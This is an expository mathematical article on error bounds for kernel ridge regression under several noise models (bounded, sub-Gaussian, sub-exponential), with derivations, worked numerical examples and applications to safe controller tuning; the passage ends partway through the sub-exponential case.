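# Pointwise confidence bounds for regression under bounded and sub-exponential noise, and their use in safe learning

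## What does an error bound at one input consist of?

Regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. The fitted curve alone does not show how far it is from the true function at a given input x, so statisticians add a confidence bound, which is a width η(x) such that the true value at x lies within η(x) of the fitted value with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses the small failure probability δ beforehand. Bounds differ mainly in what they assume about the noise. Some need a hard limit on the size of a noise value, others only a limit on its variance, and the more the user knows about the noise, the narrower the bound can be. Such bounds matter most in safe learning, where a system has to act on its estimates while they are still rough.

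Controller tuning is the standard example. An engineer looks for the settings at which a controller works best, and can judge a setting only by running the plant with it. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) describes a chemical reactor whose temperature must not pass a critical value in any trial run. Engineers have tuned quadrotors and legged robots under the same kind of restriction.

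Let f(x) be the safety margin at setting x, such as the gap between the critical temperature and the highest temperature in the run. The learner may try x only if f(x) is above a limit, which Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) set at zero in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. Since f is unknown, the learner can only check whether the prediction minus η(x) is above the limit. If η(x) is too small, a dangerous run can pass this check, and if it is too large, the learner never leaves the few settings declared safe at the start. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set η(x) to 2 or 3 times the model's standard deviation, which may produce cautious behaviour but often voids the guarantee.

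### The fit as a weighted sum

Suppose the learner has measured the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Each measurement is the true value plus a noise value:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

The noise values have mean zero. If their mean is some other known number, the learner subtracts it from the measurements. An unknown offset, such as that of a sensor that always reads half a degree high, is more serious because repeating the measurement doesn't remove it.

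Measurements at n inputs do not limit f anywhere else without an assumption that rules out wild jumps in between. This is why, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, nobody can certify a way of acting as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown system. Kernel methods make two such assumptions. One is the choice of a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how similar the values of f at two inputs should be. A common choice, exp(−(x − x′)²), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel generates a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function f in that space has a norm ‖f‖, a number that grows as the function gets rougher.

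The other assumption is a bound B on the norm of the unknown function, ‖f‖ ≤ B. If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) = 1, this implies that f(x) lies between −B and B everywhere, before any measurement. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a trustworthy value of B is rarely available in practice, but the derivation below assumes that B is correct.

Kernel ridge regression picks the function g that minimises

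Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ²‖g‖².

The sum penalises misfit to the data and the term ρ²‖g‖² penalises roughness. The regularisation parameter ρ > 0 sets how much misfit the learner accepts for a smoother curve. (Some papers write λ instead of ρ, and some divide the sum by n, so their constants need converting.) The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the minimiser μ has a closed form:

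μ(x) = h₁(x)y₁ + … + hₙ(x)yₙ, with h(x) = (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), I is the identity matrix, and k(x) is the column of the n values k(xᵢ, x). The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights h(x) depend on the kernel, ρ, x and the measurement locations, but not on the measured values.

The same μ also comes out of a Bayesian calculation. Treat f as a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose covariance is the kernel, and treat the noise as Gaussian with variance ρ². The mean of f given the data is then exactly μ(x), and its variance given the data is

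σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x).

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) covers this equivalence in detail. The bounds discussed here use μ and σ only as formulas, treating f as a fixed, unknown function and only the noise as random.

### Splitting the error

Putting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ into the weighted sum gives

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x)f(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ hᵢ(x)εᵢ.

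The bracket is the error that would remain if every measurement were noise-free, and the sum after it is the noise term. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, attribute these terms to two separate sources of uncertainty, too little exploration and noisy data. Earlier bounds expressed both through the single quantity σ(x). Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, start from the same split. The derivation below is the one Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, use for all their noise models.

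In an RKHS, evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking an inner product with the kernel at that point: f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. The bracket is therefore a single inner product, ⟨f, d⟩, where

d = k(·, x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x)k(·, xᵢ).

The function d is what remains of the kernel function at x after subtracting the weighted kernel functions at the measured inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an inner product is at most the product of the two norms, so the bracket is at most ‖f‖·‖d‖, and hence at most B‖d‖. What is left is to compute ‖d‖. Multiplying out the square gives

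‖d‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x)ᵀh + hᵀKh.

The definition of the weights means that k(x) = (K + ρ²I)h, and so hᵀKh = k(x)ᵀh − ρ²‖h‖₂², where ‖h‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Substituting this,

‖d‖² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀh − ρ²‖h‖₂² = σ²(x) − ρ²‖h(x)‖₂².

Write σ̃(x) for the square root of this quantity. The triangle inequality then yields

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + |Σᵢ hᵢ(x)εᵢ|, where σ̃² = σ² − ρ²‖h‖₂².

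The product B·σ̃(x) is the exploration term. The derivation doesn't use probability, so the inequality holds at every input and for every possible set of noise values. Probability enters the error bound only through the noise term.

The exploration term also cannot be smaller for these weights if the learner knows only B about f. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) proves that σ̃(x) equals the largest noise-free error over all functions of norm 1, so some function of norm B produces an error of B·σ̃(x). Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for weighted sums of function values with any weights, this worst-case error over functions of norm 1 equals the root-mean-square error when f is drawn from the Gaussian process.

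The identity can be rearranged as σ² = σ̃² + ρ²‖h‖₂², and the kernel ridge weights minimize the right-hand side. Other weights could lower the exploration term, but only by making the weight vector longer, which lets more noise into the estimate.

Measured values can tighten the exploration part when fitting them requires much of the norm that B allows f. Reed and colleagues replace B·σ̃(x) by σ(x)·√(B² − c), where c is a lower estimate of the squared norm needed to fit the data. They find c by minimising a quadratic expression over all noise values that a known noise limit permits. Neither expression for the exploration part is always smaller than the other.

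### One input, measured many times

Suppose the learner measures a single input x n times, with k(x, x) = 1, and wants the bound at that same input. Every entry of K is then 1, and every weight comes out as

hᵢ = 1/(n + ρ²).

The prediction is nearly the plain average, pulled slightly towards zero. The posterior variance is σ² = ρ²/(n + ρ²), the squared length of the weight vector is n/(n + ρ²)², and subtracting ρ² times the latter from the former leaves σ̃ = ρ²/(n + ρ²). The exploration term is therefore

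Bρ²/(n + ρ²).

With n = 99, ρ = 1 and B = 5, the exploration term equals 0.05. In this case the term consists only of the pull towards zero, which shrinks like 1/n. A bound that used B·σ(x) in its place would have 0.5, ten times as much, because σ(x) = 0.1 still includes the effect of noise.

Now suppose the learner predicts at another input x′, where it has taken no measurements, and k(x, x′) = 0.8 (with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), the two inputs are about 0.47 apart). The same algebra gives σ̃(x′) ≈ 0.60, so the exploration term is about 3.0. More measurements at x would barely reduce this term, because they can't bring σ̃(x′) below √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

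In the version of Reed and colleagues, the exploration part at these two inputs depends on f(x). If f(x) is 4, close to the maximum of 5, the exploration part at x′ can be as low as 1.8, because reaching 4 at x uses so much of the function's norm that little is left for unexpected variation nearby. If f(x) is 0, the exploration part at x is at least 0.5, compared with 0.05 from B·σ̃.

### The noise term and three sizes of the weights

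The noise term is a weighted sum of the noise values. If the learner chose the measurement inputs without regard to earlier noise, the weights are constants, and three measures of their size determine how large the sum can get.

If no noise value can exceed m in absolute size, the noise term is at most m‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ = Σ|hᵢ| is the sum of absolute weights. The noise term reaches this maximum when every noise value has size m and the same sign as its weight. Reed and colleagues use this worst case to build a bound with no failure probability.

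The typical size of the noise term is proportional to the Euclidean length ‖h‖₂ = √(Σhᵢ²). Variances of independent noise values add, so if each value has standard deviation τ, the noise term has standard deviation τ‖h‖₂.

The largest absolute entry, ‖h‖∞ = max|hᵢ|, measures how far a single noise value can move the prediction. It matters when the main risk is rare, very large noise values. Teutsch and colleagues' formulas use it alongside the Euclidean length for sub-exponential noise (defined below) and for bounded noise with small variance.

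In the repeated-measurement example with n = 99 and ρ = 1, the norms ‖h‖₁, ‖h‖₂ and ‖h‖∞ are 0.99, 0.0995 and 0.01. If each noise value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the noise term could reach 0.99, almost as large as the noise in a single measurement, but its standard deviation is only about 0.1. Nearly all the benefit of repetition therefore depends on accepting some failure probability. The weight concentration r = ‖h‖∞/‖h‖₂ measures how large the biggest single weight is relative to all the weights together. It is 1/√n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single measurement decides the prediction.

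The example also makes the role of ρ concrete. Allow c standard deviations for the noise term, and the full width is

(Bρ² + cτ√n)/(n + ρ²).

The bound grows with ρ when B√n is larger than cτ and shrinks with ρ when it is smaller. With B = 5, τ = 10 and c = 3, heavier smoothing (a larger ρ) narrows the bound only while there are fewer than 36 measurements. Some older theorems fix the value of ρ. Reed and colleagues point out that one widely used result requires ρ² = 1 + 2/n and another requires ρ to equal the noise limit, whereas the split holds for any positive ρ. Changing ρ changes both the prediction and the width.

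### Four classes of noise

Bounding the noise term requires some knowledge of the noise. Teutsch and colleagues consider four classes of noise, each of which limits how often large values occur. Two of the classes do this by bounding E[exp(λε)], the average of exp(λε). Large noise values increase this average steeply, so bounding it also bounds the tails of the distribution.

| Class | Condition on a noise value ε with mean zero | A real source |
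|---|---|---|
| Bounded, noise limit m | ε always lies between −m and m | Sensor readings after a filter has rejected outliers |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance proxy R² | E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every λ | Thermal noise in a resistor |
| Sub-exponential (ν, α) | E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²ν²/2) for all λ between −1/α and 1/α | Errors in wind-power forecasts |
| Finite variance τ² | E[ε²] ≤ τ² | Changes in the size of companies |

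Reed and colleagues give the example of filtered sensors and add that a physical system cannot travel an infinite distance in one time step. The other three examples come from Teutsch and colleagues.

A sub-Gaussian variable has tails no heavier than a normal variable with variance R². A sub-exponential variable behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation ν for small deviations, but its tails may fall off only exponentially, on the scale α. Each class contains the one above it in the table. Noise with limit m is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy m², and sub-Gaussian noise is sub-exponential with ν = R and any α, however small. Sub-exponential noise has a variance of at most ν².

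The converses of these implications are all false. Gaussian noise is sub-Gaussian but unbounded. Laplace noise, which Vakili and colleagues include in their experiments, has exponential tails, so it is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Log-normal noise has finite variance but is not sub-exponential, because E[exp(λε)] is infinite for every positive λ.

Because the noise classes are nested, a formula for a wide class also holds for any narrower one, but the bound it gives is looser. In one set of experiments, Teutsch and colleagues use noise bounded by m with a standard deviation of m/5. Its variance is m²/25, but a learner who knows only the limit m has to use the variance proxy m², which is 25 times as large. Overstating a parameter also keeps the bound valid but makes it wider.

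Assuming too narrow a class of noise is unsafe, and this matters in practice. Most safe-tuning algorithms assume sub-Gaussian noise of the same strength at every setting, but Tokmak and colleagues list cases that break this assumption: network delays, radar and LiDAR (laser ranging) measurements, and machines whose measurement noise depends strongly on the parameters being tuned.

### One input, or all of them

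A bound with failure probability δ can carry two quite different guarantees, and in symbols they differ only in the order of two phrases. A pointwise bound satisfies

for every x: P[ |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A uniform bound satisfies

P[ for every x: |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

P is the probability over the noise. In the pointwise version, the input is fixed before the data are seen, and the bound fails at that input with probability at most δ. The noise values that make the bound fail may differ from one input to another. The uniform version requires the bound to hold at all inputs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that refits after each new measurement may need a stronger guarantee, in which the event inside P covers all inputs and all times together.

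With δ = 0.05 and 100 candidate settings, a pointwise bound can fail at each setting with probability 5%. If the failures were independent, at least one would occur with probability 99.4%. In kernel regression they are not independent, because every prediction uses the same noise values. The actual probability may be much lower, but the pointwise guarantee does not determine it. Selection adds to the problem because the learner picks settings with a high predicted safety margin, which favors settings where noise has pushed the prediction too high.

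The distinction between pointwise and uniform bounds matters only for the noise term, since the exploration term covers every input with certainty, but it is easy to miss. Reed and colleagues follow their pointwise theorem with a corollary headed "Uniform Error Bounds", which replaces η(x) by its largest value over a region. This makes the width constant, but "for every x" still stands outside the probability, so the guarantee remains pointwise. Molodchyk and colleagues also define their bound with "for every x" outside the probability, but their safety proof applies it to an input that their algorithm selected using the data, which requires a uniform bound. All three of them co-wrote the 2026 paper with Teutsch, which acknowledges that neither earlier work provides bounds that hold uniformly over the inputs.

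## If the noise cannot exceed a known limit, how small can the bound be?

In the inequality |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + |S|, only the noise term S = Σᵢ hᵢ(x)εᵢ remains to be bounded. Suppose every noise value εᵢ lies between −m and m. How narrow a bound the learner can justify then depends on what else it knows: the measured values, the independence of the noise, its variance, or its whole distribution.

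This section uses the earlier example of 99 measurements at a single input (‖h‖₁ = 0.99, ‖h‖₂ = 0.0995, ‖h‖∞ = 0.01, exploration term 0.05), now with m = 1.

### The worst case

In the worst case the noise term is m‖h‖₁, and Theorem 2 of Reed and colleagues adds this to their version of the exploration part:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² − c) + m‖h(x)‖₁.

The inequality holds with certainty and does not require the noise to be independent or have mean zero, so it also covers a sensor with an unknown offset of at most m.

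This generality makes the bound wide. In the example, ‖h‖₁ = n/(n + ρ²), so the noise part rises towards m as n grows. Repeating the measurement cannot reduce it, because the bound must also hold when all n readings are shifted by m.

### What the measured values rule out

The formula m‖h‖₁ also allows for noise values that the readings rule out. Suppose m = 1 and two readings at the same input are 3 and 5. The true value must lie within 1 of both, so it is 4. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning. Its upper limit at x is the largest value of f(x) among all functions f that have norm at most B and pass within m of every reading, and its lower limit is the smallest. No correct interval based on B, m and the data alone can be narrower.

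The search runs over infinitely many functions, but one can prove that only a function's values at the measured inputs and at x matter. Let z be the vector of these values and K₊ the matrix of kernel values among the same inputs. The smallest norm of any function with these values is √(zᵀK₊⁻¹z). The learner therefore maximises the last entry of z, the value at x, subject to zᵀK₊⁻¹z ≤ B² and |zᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ m for each reading yᵢ. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. A further measurement only adds constraints, so it never widens the interval.

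If all the measurements are taken at one input, the true value lies between (largest reading − m) and (smallest reading + m), cut off at −B and B. How narrow this interval gets depends on how close the readings come to the noise limits. If the noise is uniform on [−m, m], the half-width averages 2m/(n + 1), which is 0.02m after 99 measurements. If the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of m/5, the 99 readings typically reach only about m/2 to either side of the true value, and the half-width is still about 0.5m. The noise limit also has to be accurate. A learner who uses 1.1 when the true limit is 1 can never get the half-width below 0.1.

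Closed formulas take less computation but give looser bounds. The noise affects both how much norm the function needs to fit the data and how far the prediction moves. Scharnhorst and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to closed formulas taking the worst noise for each effect separately. The formula of Reed and colleagues also does this, since c comes from the noise values that make the data easiest to fit and m‖h‖₁ from those that move the prediction furthest. On a two-dimensional test function with 100 measurements on a grid and a noise limit of 1, Scharnhorst and colleagues found an average width of 8.93 for the optimal interval along one slice, against 21.13 for a closed formula. With randomly placed measurements, the widths were 18.96 and 34.62.

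The optimal interval requires solving two such problems for every input x. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, found a simpler solution for a different condition, a limit E² on the total energy Σεᵢ² of the noise. For every ρ > 0,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² + E²/ρ² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y),

where y is the column of measured values, and μ and σ use the same ρ. The idea is to replace the two limits ‖f‖² ≤ B² and Σεᵢ² ≤ E² by the single limit ‖f‖² + Σεᵢ²/ρ² ≤ B² + E²/ρ². Fitting the data uses up at least yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y of this budget, and only the remainder can move f(x) away from the prediction. Merging the limits admits some combinations of function and noise that the separate limits exclude, so a single ρ generally gives too wide an interval. Their Theorem 1 proves that nothing is lost if the learner searches over ρ at each x, once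 for the upper end of the interval and once for the lower end. The search over functions has become a search over one number.

Noise with limit m has energy at most nm², so the result applies to it, but it doesn't use the limit on each single value. In the example, nm² only implies that the true value lies within √(m² − v) of the average reading, where v is the variance of the readings. This distance is about 0.98 for noise with standard deviation 0.2 and 0.82 for uniform noise. Lahr and colleagues observed the same stagnation in a simulation with up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements. With few measurements, their bound was much narrower than a standard probabilistic bound at 99% confidence, but after a certain number it hardly improved, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking.

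Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extended the method to functions with several outputs and to limits on each noise value. Each measurement has its own parameter ρᵢ. The term E²/ρ² becomes Σm²/ρᵢ², and the matrix ρ²I becomes a diagonal matrix with entries ρᵢ². Minimising over all the ρᵢ recovers the optimal interval of Scharnhorst and colleagues. Every positive choice of the ρᵢ gives a valid bound, so the learner can stop the search at any time. Making ρᵢ very large effectively removes measurement i. In a simulated quadrotor problem with 1,000 measurements, more than 95% of the best ρᵢ went to infinity, so a small fraction of the data determined the interval.

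In the quadrotor problem, tighter intervals also took longer to compute. Lahr and colleagues measured how far each method's interval exceeded the optimal one, as a fraction of the interval known before any measurement. With 1,000 measurements, the closed formula of Reed and colleagues took 0.05 seconds per evaluation and exceeded the optimum by 0.71 on average. An iterative method from Scharnhorst and colleagues took 2.7 seconds and exceeded it by 0.19, and a general-purpose solver needed about five minutes to compute the optimum. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two faster methods because they use a single noise limit, while the optimum takes into account that the simulated wind was stronger in some directions than in others. This difference accounts for the iterative method's excess of 0.19. With 100 measurements, the closed formula's excess reached 2.09 at worst, so its interval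 was wider than the one known beforehand. Users of such formulas should always cut the interval off at −B and B.

### Hoeffding's inequality

If the noise values are independent with mean zero, and the learner chose the measurement inputs without regard to the noise, the worst case is extremely unlikely with many measurements. Hoeffding's inequality quantifies this in three steps.

**One noise value.** The function exp(λε) is convex in ε, so between −m and m it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

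exp(λε) ≤ [(m − ε)/(2m)]·exp(−λm) + [(m + ε)/(2m)]·exp(λm).

Taking expectations removes the ε term on the right, because ε has mean zero, and leaves cosh(λm). The power series of cosh(λm) has terms (λm)²ᵏ/(2k)!, and that of exp(λ²m²/2) has terms (λm)²ᵏ/(2ᵏk!). Because (2k)! is at least 2ᵏk!, we get E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²m²/2), so bounded noise has variance proxy m².

**The weighted sum.** For independent noise values the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

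E[exp(λS)] = Πᵢ E[exp(λhᵢεᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²m²‖h‖₂²/2).

The Euclidean length appears here because the squared weights add up in the exponent. This step requires constant weights, because the product would not separate if they depended on earlier noise.

**The tail.** Markov's inequality limits the chance that a positive quantity is large by its average, so for every λ > 0

P[S ≥ t] ≤ exp(−λt)·E[exp(λS)] ≤ exp(−λt + λ²m²‖h‖₂²/2).

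The choice λ = t/(m²‖h‖₂²) makes the right-hand side smallest and yields exp(−t²/(2m²‖h‖₂²)). The same limit holds for S ≤ −t, which doubles the probability. Setting the total equal to δ and writing L for ln(2/δ) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|S| ≤ √(2L)·m·‖h‖₂.

In the example, the Hoeffding bound is 0.27 for δ = 0.05, compared with 0.99 in the worst case. The bound grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ enters only through the square root of a logarithm. It is 0.39 for δ = 0.001 and 0.54 for δ = 10⁻⁶. With very few measurements, the worst-case bound m‖h‖₁ is smaller. For n equal weights this happens when n < 2L, which means seven measurements or fewer at δ = 0.05.

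A learner who knows only m cannot improve much on Hoeffding's inequality. The noise might be +m or −m with equal chance, and if there are many small weights, S is nearly normal with standard deviation m‖h‖₂. Any bound that holds with probability 95% for such noise must be at least about 1.96·m‖h‖₂, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.72·m‖h‖₂. At δ = 0.001 the factors are 3.29 and 3.90.

Theorem 1 of Reed and colleagues contains the same noise term in another notation. They define λₓ = 4m²‖h‖₂² and bound the noise term by √(λₓL/2), which equals √(2L)·m‖h‖₂. The factor 4 comes from the general form of Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the squared length of the interval containing each term of the sum. For hᵢεᵢ, that length is 2m|hᵢ|. The general form gives a smaller bound when the noise limits are not symmetric about zero. For example, mean-zero noise between −0.5 and 1.5 has m = 1.5, but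 the general form replaces m with half the interval's length, which is 1, so the bound shrinks by a third.

The bound is smaller than the worst case only because it assumes independent, zero-mean noise. If every reading in the example is too high by 0.4, the noise term is about 0.40, while the full bound at δ = 0.05 is only 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. The bound then fails on every such data set, and more measurements make this worse because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. Lahr and colleagues give the same warning in their 2025 comparison with probabilistic bounds.

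### The refined exploration term

The factor √(B² − c) in both theorems of Reed and colleagues comes from a different application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality than the one that gives B·σ̃(x). Write G for (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ and f(X) for the column of true values at the measured inputs, and define a modified inner product

{f, g} = ⟨f, g⟩ − f(X)ᵀG g(X).

The subtracted part never exceeds the original when f = g, because a function needs at least the squared norm f(X)ᵀG f(X) to take the values f(X). The product of f with the kernel function at x is {f, k(·, x)} = f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x)f(xᵢ), the noise-free error. The product of k(·, x) with itself is σ²(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore limits the noise-free error to

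σ(x)·√(‖f‖² − f(X)ᵀG f(X)).

The learner does not know f(X), but it knows that f(X) equals the readings minus some noise within the limits. It can therefore compute

c = min (y − v)ᵀG(y − v), over all v with |vᵢ| ≤ m,

which is at most f(X)ᵀG f(X). This is a quadratic problem with simple limits on each variable, and the learner has to solve it only once per data set, since x does not appear in it.

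Suppose f(x) = 4 in the example, and take the unmeasured input x′ with k(x, x′) = 0.8, where B·σ̃(x′) is 3.0. If the noise is always +1 or −1, the readings are 3 and 5 in about equal numbers, c is about 15.7, and the refined exploration term at x′ is 1.85. If the noise is tiny, all readings are close to 4. The learner must then allow for the possibility that every reading is too high by 1, so c falls to 8.9 and the term rises to 2.4. Small noise gives a worse result than large noise here because the learner knows only the limit m, and large noise narrows the range of possible values of f(x) more.

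Neither exploration term involves probability, so the learner may use whichever is smaller at x, even though c depends on the readings. The optimal intervals of Scharnhorst and colleagues don't involve probability either. They are always correct if B and m are, so the learner may intersect them with a probabilistic interval without increasing δ.

### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality treats noise that is usually small exactly like noise that always has size m. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. Let τ be an upper limit on the noise's standard deviation, known in advance (an estimate from the data has an error of its own). The quantity to bound is again E[exp(λε)], which now expands into a series:

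E[exp(λε)] = 1 + λ²E[ε²]/2 + λ³E[ε³]/6 + …

The average of εᵏ is at most mᵏ⁻²τ² in absolute value, because k − 2 of the factors are at most m. Since k! is at least 2·3ᵏ⁻², the terms are no larger than those of a geometric series, and for 0 < λ < 3/m

E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp( λ²τ² / (2(1 − λm/3)) ).

For small λ this is the behaviour of a normal variable with variance τ², and the factor 1 − λm/3 corrects for rare values of size m. In the weighted sum, the term hᵢεᵢ has variance at most hᵢ²τ² and absolute value at most M = m‖h‖∞. Multiplying the averages gives the same expression for S, with V = τ²‖h‖₂² in place of τ² and M in place of m. Markov's inequality with λ = t/(V + Mt/3) then yields

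P[|S| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp( −t² / (2V + (2/3)Mt) ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ turns it into a quadratic equation for the deviation t,

t² − (2/3)LM·t − 2LV = 0,

with the positive root

t = LM/3 + √(L²M²/9 + 2LV).

The root of a sum is at most the sum of the roots, which gives the simpler but slightly larger form that Teutsch and colleagues state in their Theorem A.1:

|S| ≤ (2/3)·L·m·‖h‖∞ + √(2L)·τ·‖h‖₂.

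The paper's proof has a misprint in its tail inequality and its quadratic equation. The variance term in both has ‖h‖∞² instead of ‖h‖₂², which would understate the variance by a factor of n for n equal weights. The root and the final formula are correct.

The second part of the simplified form is Hoeffding's bound with τ in place of m. The first part accounts for possible large noise values. With equal weights, the first part shrinks like 1/n and the second like 1/√n, so with many measurements the bound depends almost entirely on the standard deviation of the noise.

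### When Bernstein beats Hoeffding

The comparison depends on the variance ratio s = τ/m, on the weight concentration r = ‖h‖∞/‖h‖₂ and on δ. The left-hand side of the quadratic equation is negative for t between zero and the root and positive beyond it. So the Bernstein bound is smaller than the Hoeffding bound exactly when the left-hand side is positive at t = √(2L)·m‖h‖₂. Inserting this value and dividing by 2Lm²‖h‖₂² gives 1 − r√(2L)/3 − s² > 0, or

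r < 3(1 − s²)/√(2L).

For the simplified form, the same comparison gives the stricter condition r < 3(1 − s)/√(2L). The relative difference is largest when the noise is often close to its limit, where the exact root allows nearly twice the weight concentration. The root is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the simplified form in practice.

The table gives the values of both forms for the example with δ = 0.05, where Hoeffding's bound is 0.270 regardless of s. The last column shows how many equally weighted measurements the learner needs before Bernstein's bound is smaller than Hoeffding's.

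| Noise, with limit m = 1 | s | Bernstein, exact root | Bernstein, simplified | Measurements needed (exact / simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.283 | 0.295 | never / never |
| Usually near the limit | 0.9 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 23 / 82 |
| Uniform | 0.58 | 0.169 | 0.181 | 2 / 5 |
| Usually far from the limit | 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.079 | 1 / 2 |

A smaller δ favours Hoeffding, because L multiplies the part of Bernstein's bound that comes from large values, while Hoeffding's bound contains only √L. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the learner needs 90 measurements instead of 23 in the row with s = 0.9. This fits experiments by Teutsch and colleagues with s = 0.2. Their bounds hold at all inputs at once, which requires a much larger number in place of L. The Hoeffding form was still smaller for most data sizes, but the Bernstein form was smaller with one-dimensional inputs and many measurements.

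For a fixed design, the learner may compute both bounds and use the smaller one at the full failure probability δ. Both formulas depend only on the kernel, the inputs, ρ, m, τ and δ, not on the measured values, so the learner could work out which bound is smaller before taking any measurements. The guarantee of that bound therefore applies unchanged.

The argument fails if the choice depends on the readings. The learner then needs both bounds to hold together, for instance by giving each a failure probability of δ/2. At δ = 0.05 this widens Hoeffding's bound by 9%. The learner can also choose the ρ that minimises B·σ̃(x) plus the noise bound without adjusting δ, since this width is known in advance too. Reed and colleagues recommend tuning ρ in the same way, but the width in their Theorem 1 contains c, which depends on the readings. The theorem assumes a fixed ρ, so it does not cover a ρ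 chosen to minimise that width. Their Theorem 2 is unaffected because it holds for all noise values within the limit.

### Noise of known shape

Sometimes the learner knows the whole distribution of the noise. For uniform noise on [−m, m] the average of exp(λε) is sinh(λm)/(λm), whose power series has terms (λm)²ᵏ/(2k + 1)!. The series of exp(λ²m²/6) has terms (λm)²ᵏ/(6ᵏk!), and (2k + 1)! is at least 6ᵏk!. It follows that

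E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²(m²/3)/2),

so uniform noise is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy m²/3. This is also its variance. No proxy can be smaller than the variance, since for λ near zero E[exp(λε)] is about 1 + λ²E[ε²]/2. Probabilists call a variable strictly sub-Gaussian when the two are equal, and *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) proves this property for the uniform distribution by a different route.

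The last two steps of Hoeffding's argument work with any variance proxy, so for uniform noise

|S| ≤ √(2L)·(m/√3)·‖h‖₂.

In the example, this bound is 0.156, compared with 0.270 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.169 from Bernstein's. It is smaller than both for any weights and any δ. Hoeffding's bound is √3 times as large, and Bernstein's is the same expression plus an allowance for large values, which is unnecessary when the noise is uniform.

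Sensors that round their output produce errors on a grid of equally spaced values. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (Atouani, Marchal and Arbel, 2025) proves that noise that takes N equally spaced values with equal probability is also strictly sub-Gaussian. The paper also provides a Python package that computes the smallest variance proxy for many other distributions.

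For noise with rare spikes, however, even the smallest variance proxy can give a larger bound than Bernstein's inequality. For example, noise that is zero in 96% of measurements and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance has variance 0.04. Its smallest variance proxy is about 0.13, because the proxy has to cover every λ, including large values at which the spikes dominate. In the example, the proxy gives a bound of 0.097 and Bernstein's inequality gives 0.068. With equal weights and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's bound is smaller with 14 or more measurements.

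## What can be said when the noise has no upper limit?

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both need a limit m on the noise, but some noise has no limit. For example, an instrument that measures how strongly a machine vibrates may square a displacement that fluctuates like a Gaussian variable, so its readings contain squared Gaussian noise, which takes very large values much more often than Gaussian noise does. A learner can still bound the noise term S = Σᵢ hᵢ(x)εᵢ if it knows the noise's sub-exponential parameters (ν, α), or only its variance. As before, the noise values are independent with mean zero, and the learner chose the inputs without regard to them.

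### Sub-exponential noise

The condition for sub-exponential noise limits E[exp(λε)] only for λ between −1/α and 1/α. For a weighted noise value hᵢεᵢ, the weight multiplies λ, so

E[exp(λhᵢεᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²hᵢ²ν²/2), provided that |λhᵢ| < 1/α.

The largest weight restricts λ most. If |λ| < 1/(α‖h‖∞), the inequality holds for all n terms, and multiplying them gives

E[exp(λS)] ≤ exp(λ²ν²‖h‖₂²/2).

The noise term is therefore also sub-exponential, with parameters N = ν‖h‖₂ and A = α‖h‖∞. If the noise varies with the input, each measurement has its own νᵢ and αᵢ, and the same steps give N² = Σhᵢ²νᵢ² and A = maxᵢ |hᵢ|αᵢ.

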